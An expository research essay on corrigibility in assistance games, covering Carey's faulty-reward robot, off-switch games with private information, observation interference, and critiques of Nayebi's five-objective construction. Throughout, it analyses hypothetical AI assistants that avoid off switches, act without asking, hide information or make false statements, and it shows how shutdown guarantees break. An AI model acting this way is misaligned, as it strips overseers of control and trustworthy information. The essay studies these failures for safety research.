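*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how easily a robot could end up with a wrong model of the reward. A human recommends actions, and a robot decides whether to follow them. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it earns 2 if θ = 0 and loses 50 if θ = 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. One time in ten, a programming mistake turns the minus sign into a plus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

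The faulty robot has the correct prior over θ and learns correctly. But it values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however she plays.

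Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it. This robot calculates that shutting down would forgo up to 54. The theorem about deference doesn't help because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Learning more about θ makes matters worse, because the surer this robot is that θ = 1, the more strongly it prefers the action that loses 50.

The agreement framework assumes that all agents share one function f, which excludes Carey's robot. If the human reported that the risky action was worth −50, a robot that expected 2 or 54 would at least have evidence that something was wrong. If she reported only θ, the two would agree and the robot would take the action.

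Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot chooses the risky one. She earns 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, because the faulty robot will do so.

Two obvious fixes fail. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a well-functioning robot shut down, so the human gets nothing. Giving it the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on should leave it indifferent to the switch, but then any small incentive can decide whether the human keeps control. She keeps it if avoiding the switch would leave the robot slightly worse off, but loses it if the robot can gain slightly by using the switch's parts for something else.

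Carey also finds a flaw in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, during which a robot obeys and checks whether its model explains the orders. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as the same, and the robot always takes the worse one when it acts for itself. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the better one and the robot's predictions look perfect. After the trial, the robot takes the worse action every time, which means it never shuts down again if shutting down was the better action.

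Russell's reply about broad priors covers a robot that is unsure which of several utility functions is right, as long as the right one is among them. For the reply to cover Carey's cases, the robot would have to be uncertain about every part of its design that might be faulty, including the signs in its reward function and its list of actions. Carey considers exact Bayesian reasoning on that scale intractable, and expects designers to use approximations that can contain their own mistakes.

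The incentive to defer is just as sensitive to other assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three: that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that her feedback is free. It finds that a minor change to any one of them can produce a robot that resists correction. It also suggests that robots that come close to accepting correction hold some promise, since coming close may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

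Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even when the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. The robot would also need some small incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach by giving deference its own utility function. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that this approach doesn't require the robot to be uncertain about what the human wants.

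## Deference when the AI also has private information

In the off-switch game, the robot gains by deferring because the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows what the action is worth. Real assistants often know things that their users don't, such as what a piece of code will do when it runs. An agreement protocol treats everyone's private information alike, so it might add most to CIRL in games where each side knows something the other doesn't.

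*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to the case where the assistant also has private information. Chance picks a state, and the human and the assistant each observe something about it. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision, as in the original game.

### An assistant that doesn't ask

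In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| The human sees | Worth of running legacy code | Worth of running modern code |
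|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The average payoff across both versions is therefore (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human follows the same rule as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant therefore runs the code without asking the human half the time, even though it shares her goals exactly and she is perfectly rational.

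Her rule suits modern code but gives the wrong answer for legacy code on both versions. She would refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it earns 3, and approve it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. The assistant can't tell her which kind of code it has, so it doesn't let her decide about legacy code.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always wait for the human's decision without loss if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. Both results hold even if neither player knows the full state.

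### Better information, less deference

An assistant does not always defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the game, which has three equally likely operating systems and two types of code.

| Operating system | Worth of running type A | Worth of running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant always waits, she approves only on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full version, the assistant runs type A without asking and waits only with type B, which raises the average to 4/3. If it still waited with both types, the average would be 7/6.

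Her new knowledge helps with type B, because she can now approve it on 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0, but those answers are wrong for type A. Before, she refused both, which at least avoided the loss of 2 for type A.

Making the assistant less informed can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues give the same explanation for all these cases. The players' information determines which sets of states they can choose to act in. An optimal pair of policies acts in the best available set, and reaching a newly available set may require more waiting or less.

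Waiting also gives the human information. In the first game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from a request that the code is modern. But the results don't depend on this inference, because Garber and colleagues find the same effects with a human who ignores the request and decides only from what she sees herself. Giving such a human more information can even lower the shared payoff, which is impossible when both players play optimally.

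### One message too few

The assistant may bypass the human because it can't tell her what it knows. Letting it send her messages can raise the payoff and never lowers it, since the players can ignore any message they have no use for. The effect on deference is less predictable. For any number of available messages, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which adding one more takes the assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

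A smaller, invented game shows how. The assistant knows which of three programs it has, the human knows which of three computers she is using, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Computer 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

| Messages the assistant can choose from | Best policy for the assistant | Average payoff |
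|---|---|---|
| None | Always wait | 10/9 |
| Two | Run X without asking, and say whether it has Y or Z | 13/9 |
| Three | Name the program and always wait | 14/9 |

With no messages, the human approves on computers 1 and 2 and refuses on computer 3, which is exactly right for program X. Two messages aren't enough to identify three programs, so if the assistant always waited for her decision, X would have to share a message with Y or Z, and the best average would be 12/9. Running X without asking loses 1 on computer 3, but it lets the assistant use one message for Y and the other for Z. With three messages, the assistant can identify every program and has no reason to bypass her.

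### Agreement without anyone in charge

In the file-deletion game, an agreement protocol gives the players the messages they lack. The assistant expects running the code to be worth 1 if the code is legacy and 0 if it is modern, so its report reveals which type of code it has. The reports in the earlier flask example revealed nothing. In the file-deletion game, the human can then approve only when the code works, which raises the average payoff from 7/4 to 2.

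They would earn the same 2 if she reported first and the assistant decided. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can report everything it sees, there is an optimal pair in which it always waits, and if the human can report everything she sees, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. When both can report everything, optimal pairs of both kinds exist, and the agreement criterion gives no reason to prefer either.

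The players can also agree while the assistant bypasses the human. Their initial expectations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differ by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the state. With a tolerance of 0.2, they meet the agreement criterion before anyone speaks, yet the assistant's best policy is still to run legacy code unasked. Agreement on the expected reward does not guarantee that the human stays in charge, so a designer who wants that must specify it as a separate aim.

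### Hiding things from the human

An assistant can also affect what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that shares the human's reward would ever hide something from her. They count an action as interference if some other action has the same effects and the same immediate reward but gives her strictly more information. They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere, even when the human also plays optimally.

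Suppose the assistant knows which of two backups is intact, and the human's screen shows which of two printers is free. She earns 1 for choosing the right backup and 0.2 for choosing the right printer. The assistant can't see what the screen shows and can only leave it on or blank it. If it always leaves the screen on, she has to guess the backup and averages 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If it blanks the screen only when the first backup is intact, she always knows which backup to use, but she sees which printer is free only half the time and guesses otherwise, so she averages 1 + 0.15 = 1.15. If the assistant could name the backup through a separate channel, it could always leave the screen on, and she would average 1.2.

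Blanking the screen destroys information, but she learns more of what she needs under the policy as a whole. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than its single actions. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities.

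The person may not always play optimally, and two common mistakes give the assistant new reasons to interfere. One is choosing by immediate reward alone. Suppose her favourite drink is worth 1 to her when fresh and 0.5 when stale, and the other drink is worth 0.6 when fresh. The assistant doesn't know whether she prefers tea or coffee. If a label shows that the coffee is stale today, she picks tea either way, and the assistant learns nothing about her preference. If the assistant hides the label, a coffee drinker picks the coffee and loses 0.1, but from then on the assistant can serve her a drink worth 1 instead of 0.6.

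Hiding the label thus helps the assistant learn what she likes. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive to hide information disappears if she plays optimally, since she would then choose with the assistant's learning in mind, as the human in the office-supplies game did. It also disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences. An agreement protocol provides a similar channel, and here such a channel makes the assistant more open with her.

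The other departure is Boltzmann noise. Suppose tea is always better than coffee for someone, by 0.5 on half of all days and by 1.5 on the rest, and she chooses with β = 0.2. If she knows only the average difference of 1, she picks coffee by mistake 0.7% of the time. If the assistant tells her the difference each day, she errs 7.6% of the time on the close days and almost never on the others, or 3.8% overall. An assistant that maximises her reward therefore doesn't tell her. An agreement protocol would make it report its expectations, which would make her beliefs more accurate but her choices worse.

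Emmons and colleagues also measured the trade-off in an experimental model. The assistant could pass on private information by interfering, but doing so destroyed other useful information. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

### Five objectives in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi keeps the human in charge by making deference the first of five objectives, each of which outweighs those below it.

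| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | α₁ = 38 |
| Preserving the off switch | minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | α₂ = 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 22 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a list of auxiliary goals | α₄ = 21 |
| Task reward | between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

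The construction is meant to satisfy five conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The system must shut down when asked, not stop people from asking, not try to get itself shut down, build only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise pursue its task.

Nayebi first proves that no single reward can guarantee all this in every environment. His proof adds three things to an ordinary decision problem: a shutdown action that earns 0 from then on, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest real one, and catastrophic states that have positive reward. An agent that maximises its total reward avoids shutdown whenever continuing earns more, tampers whenever it can, and passes through a catastrophic state to reach a large enough reward.

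However, a weighted sum of five objectives is also a single reward. If the tampering action could replace that sum too, Nayebi's agent would tamper. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to his positive result because the game he analyzes has no such action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the version from the AAAI 2026 machine-ethics workshop, adds a penalty for changes to the agent's own objectives, but the penalty deters tampering only if tampering can't remove it.

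The main theorem concerns one round of the partially observable off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages. It requires the weights to decrease from α₁ to α₅ and to satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the smallest impact, other than zero, that the fourth objective can register. The weights in the table meet these conditions for B = 5, as in the file-deletion game, and c = 1/2. The theorem states that every optimal policy then waits, leaves the switch alone, tells only the truth, has no impact on the auxiliary goals, and pursues the task as well as these limits allow.

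Waiting raises the weighted deference score by 2 × 38 = 76 compared with acting. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can together favor acting by at most 44 + 21 + 10 = 75, so the assistant always waits.

Proofs that an added safety mechanism works are older than this framework, which Nayebi presents as the first of its kind. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) describes a safety layer for agents that maximise a utility function and proves that it works in a large set of non-hostile environments.

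### Does it hold for any human?

Nayebi claims that the theorem holds for any distribution of information and any degree of human rationality, and his slides for *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describe the result as independent of the human's policy. This is right about waiting, because the assistant earns the deference score by waiting, whatever the human knows or does next. In the file-deletion game, it waits even when the code is legacy code, and none of the reversals that Garber and colleagues found can occur.

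The claim fails for truthfulness. Suppose the human approves a deletion only if the assistant tells her outright that the files are duplicates. The assistant is 99% sure that they are. Deleting duplicates is worth 5, deleting originals is worth −5, and the deletion affects none of the auxiliary goals. If the assistant makes the statement, it expects to gain 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 5 = 4.9 from the task and lose 0.01 × 44 = 0.44 on truthfulness. If it stays quiet, it gains nothing. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore makes a statement that is false one time in a hundred, even though the weights satisfy all the conditions under which the theorem guarantees that every message is true.

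Nayebi's proof replaces each false message with a true one and leaves the rest unchanged. An assistant that can't see the whole state can't do this, because it doesn't know which of its messages are false. With a more flexible human, it could instead say that its scan found duplicates, which it knows is true, and let her draw the conclusion. So whether the theorem holds depends on the human.

A strict order of priority would prevent this trade. The assistant would first make its messages as likely to be true as possible and consider the task only to break ties, so it would stay silent about the duplicates. But an assistant that is never quite certain of anything would then hardly ever consider the task.

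A commenter raised this problem under *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's forum post about his two papers. The commenter argued that an agent with strict priorities will in practice attend only to its first priority, unless it is certain how its actions affect it. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are tests of a single step, so the best action under them doesn't depend on predictions about the future. The commenter accepted that the formalism works as intended, but thought it would be hard to build an AI system with the right kind of short-sightedness.

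The reply works best for deference because an assistant knows for certain whether it is waiting. It may not know whether a message is true or how much effect an action will have, because both depend on a state it may not fully observe.

Low impact creates a further conflict, because the fourth objective also counts the effects of actions that the human has approved. Suppose the assistant is now certain that the files are duplicates, but one of the two auxiliary goals is that deleted files stay recoverable. An approved deletion then has an impact of 1/2, so the penalty is 21/2 = 10.5, while the task is worth only 5. The assistant does better by staying silent so that the human refuses. Its silence counts as truthful because it has said nothing false. The theorem assumes that some truthful message always reduces the impact to zero, but this assumption fails when the useful action is irreversible.

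### Many rounds

In the version with many rounds, the assistant maximises the discounted sum of its weighted scores, and a refusal shuts it down permanently. After that, it no longer waits for anyone, so it stops earning the deference score.

Suppose that this round, the person on duty will answer any request by switching the assistant off, and next round a colleague who approves everything takes over. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an assistant that waits scores +1 on deference now and nothing afterwards. One that does something harmless without asking avoids shutdown and can go on deferring, so it scores −1 now and up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 later, for a total of up to 8. Nayebi's reply about single-step tests doesn't cover this case, because his objective, as written, adds up the scores from all rounds. An agent that looked only one round ahead on the four safety objectives would wait.

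His theorem for many rounds excludes such cases by requiring every safety margin to be larger than the most that the future could matter. For low impact the margin is cα₄ − 2Bα₅, and the requirement is

cα₄ − 2Bα₅ > 2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

The left side is less than α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, it is less than a quarter of the sum in brackets. The condition can therefore hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/4, which means that γ is below 1/9. The next round then counts for less than a ninth of the present one, so the agent is very short-sighted. Nayebi's appendix gives a looser limit of 1/3 and suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger. But once γ reaches 1/2, the required margin is at least the full range of one round's reward, however tightly the designer clips, and no margin can exceed that range.

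Within these limits, the theorem bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies, or has an impact on the auxiliary goals. The bound combines errors in the learned objectives with errors in planning. For a single round and the weights in the table, it is about 3.1 times the combined error, so a combined error of 0.01 limits the failure probability to about 3%.

For T rounds, the bound includes the factor

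1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

With γ = 0.05, this factor is 421 for three rounds and about 540 billion for ten. The bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In the forum post, Nayebi describes the failure probability as growing linearly and not exponentially, which is true of its growth with the error.

Two other guarantees for many rounds are even weaker. The first limits the probability that a meter of lost control, which runs from 0 to 1, passes 0.5 within ten rounds. If the assistant commits none of the failures above, that limit is 98.8%. The second is that the human ends up no worse off than if she had shut the assistant down at the start. Its proof requires the expected task reward in every round to be at least B, the highest possible reward. The expected reward must therefore equal B, and the formula then allows no error.

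### The cost of waiting for a poorly informed human

The action in the earlier example is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the assistant knows which it is and the human doesn't, the assistant would earn 6 on average by acting on its own knowledge. If it waits for her decision and can't tell her anything, she approves every time and they earn 2 on average. Waiting then lowers the average payoff by 4, the same amount the robot gained by deferring when the human was the one who knew.

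The loss from waiting falls to zero if the assistant can tell her which it is and she acts on it. If she still errs one time in ten, the loss is 1. Nayebi's objectives give the assistant some reason to tell her, because a truthful message that leads her to the right decision raises the task reward. In the file-deletion game, waiting without messages falls short of the optimal policy by 3/4, but with an honest report of the code type the players earn the full 2 and she keeps the decision.

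These figures assume that the assistant is right about what it knows. It can be wrong, as with the robot whose faulty prior made it 99% sure of a doubtful action. An assistant that always waits gives the human a chance to stop such an action, but this protects her only if she uses it. Nayebi proves that an assistant can meet his conditions for a single round and still do harm. In his example, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, so a human who approves everything gets −2.

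To guarantee a benefit, he adds two assumptions. The human must refuse whenever acting looks worse than shutting down, given what she has seen and heard, and shutting down must be worth at least 0 on average. The expected task reward is then at least 0 in a single round. This guarantee requires the human to be rational, which the theorem about waiting did not. She may still get far less than she could. The uninformed human who approves every time meets both assumptions and gets 2 out of a possible 6.

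### Learning the five objectives

Nayebi argues that his construction reduces the remaining problem to ordinary machine learning, and he suggests a measure for each objective in current language models. He suggests measuring deference by the probability that the model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness by factual accuracy checked against retrieved documents. For the off switch, he proposes estimating how far the model's actions influence whether people can reach it. He proposes measuring low impact by distances between the model's internal representations, and task performance by an ordinary reward learned from human feedback. He offers no experiments with these measures, and he acknowledges that the honesty and impact measures work over the length of a chat but would need richer data for agents that work for hours.

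A model may be very likely to stop when told to and still influence whether anyone tells it to. Two outcomes may have similar representations even though the files are recoverable in only one of them. Because the agent's priorities are fixed, it will satisfy a measure before it considers the task, even if the measure misses such differences.

The theorems behind the bounds also assume a limit on the largest error over every possible history, although the paper's summary describes objectives learned to a given mean squared error. An estimate can have a low mean squared error and still be far off in a rare history, which may be the one in which someone tries to switch the AI off. For example, an estimate that is off by 10 in one history out of a million and exact in the rest has a mean squared error of 0.0001 but a largest error of 10.

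Nayebi chose five objectives partly because adding more makes agreement harder to reach, but the fourth averages over as many auxiliary goals as the designer includes. None of the other objectives forbids harming people, for example, so a designer would have to add people's safety as an auxiliary goal. With 20 yes-or-no goals, destroying one changes the fourth objective's score by only 1/20. To keep a task reward of up to 5 from outweighing that change, the weight on this low-impact objective has to exceed 200, and the three weights above it have to rise as well.
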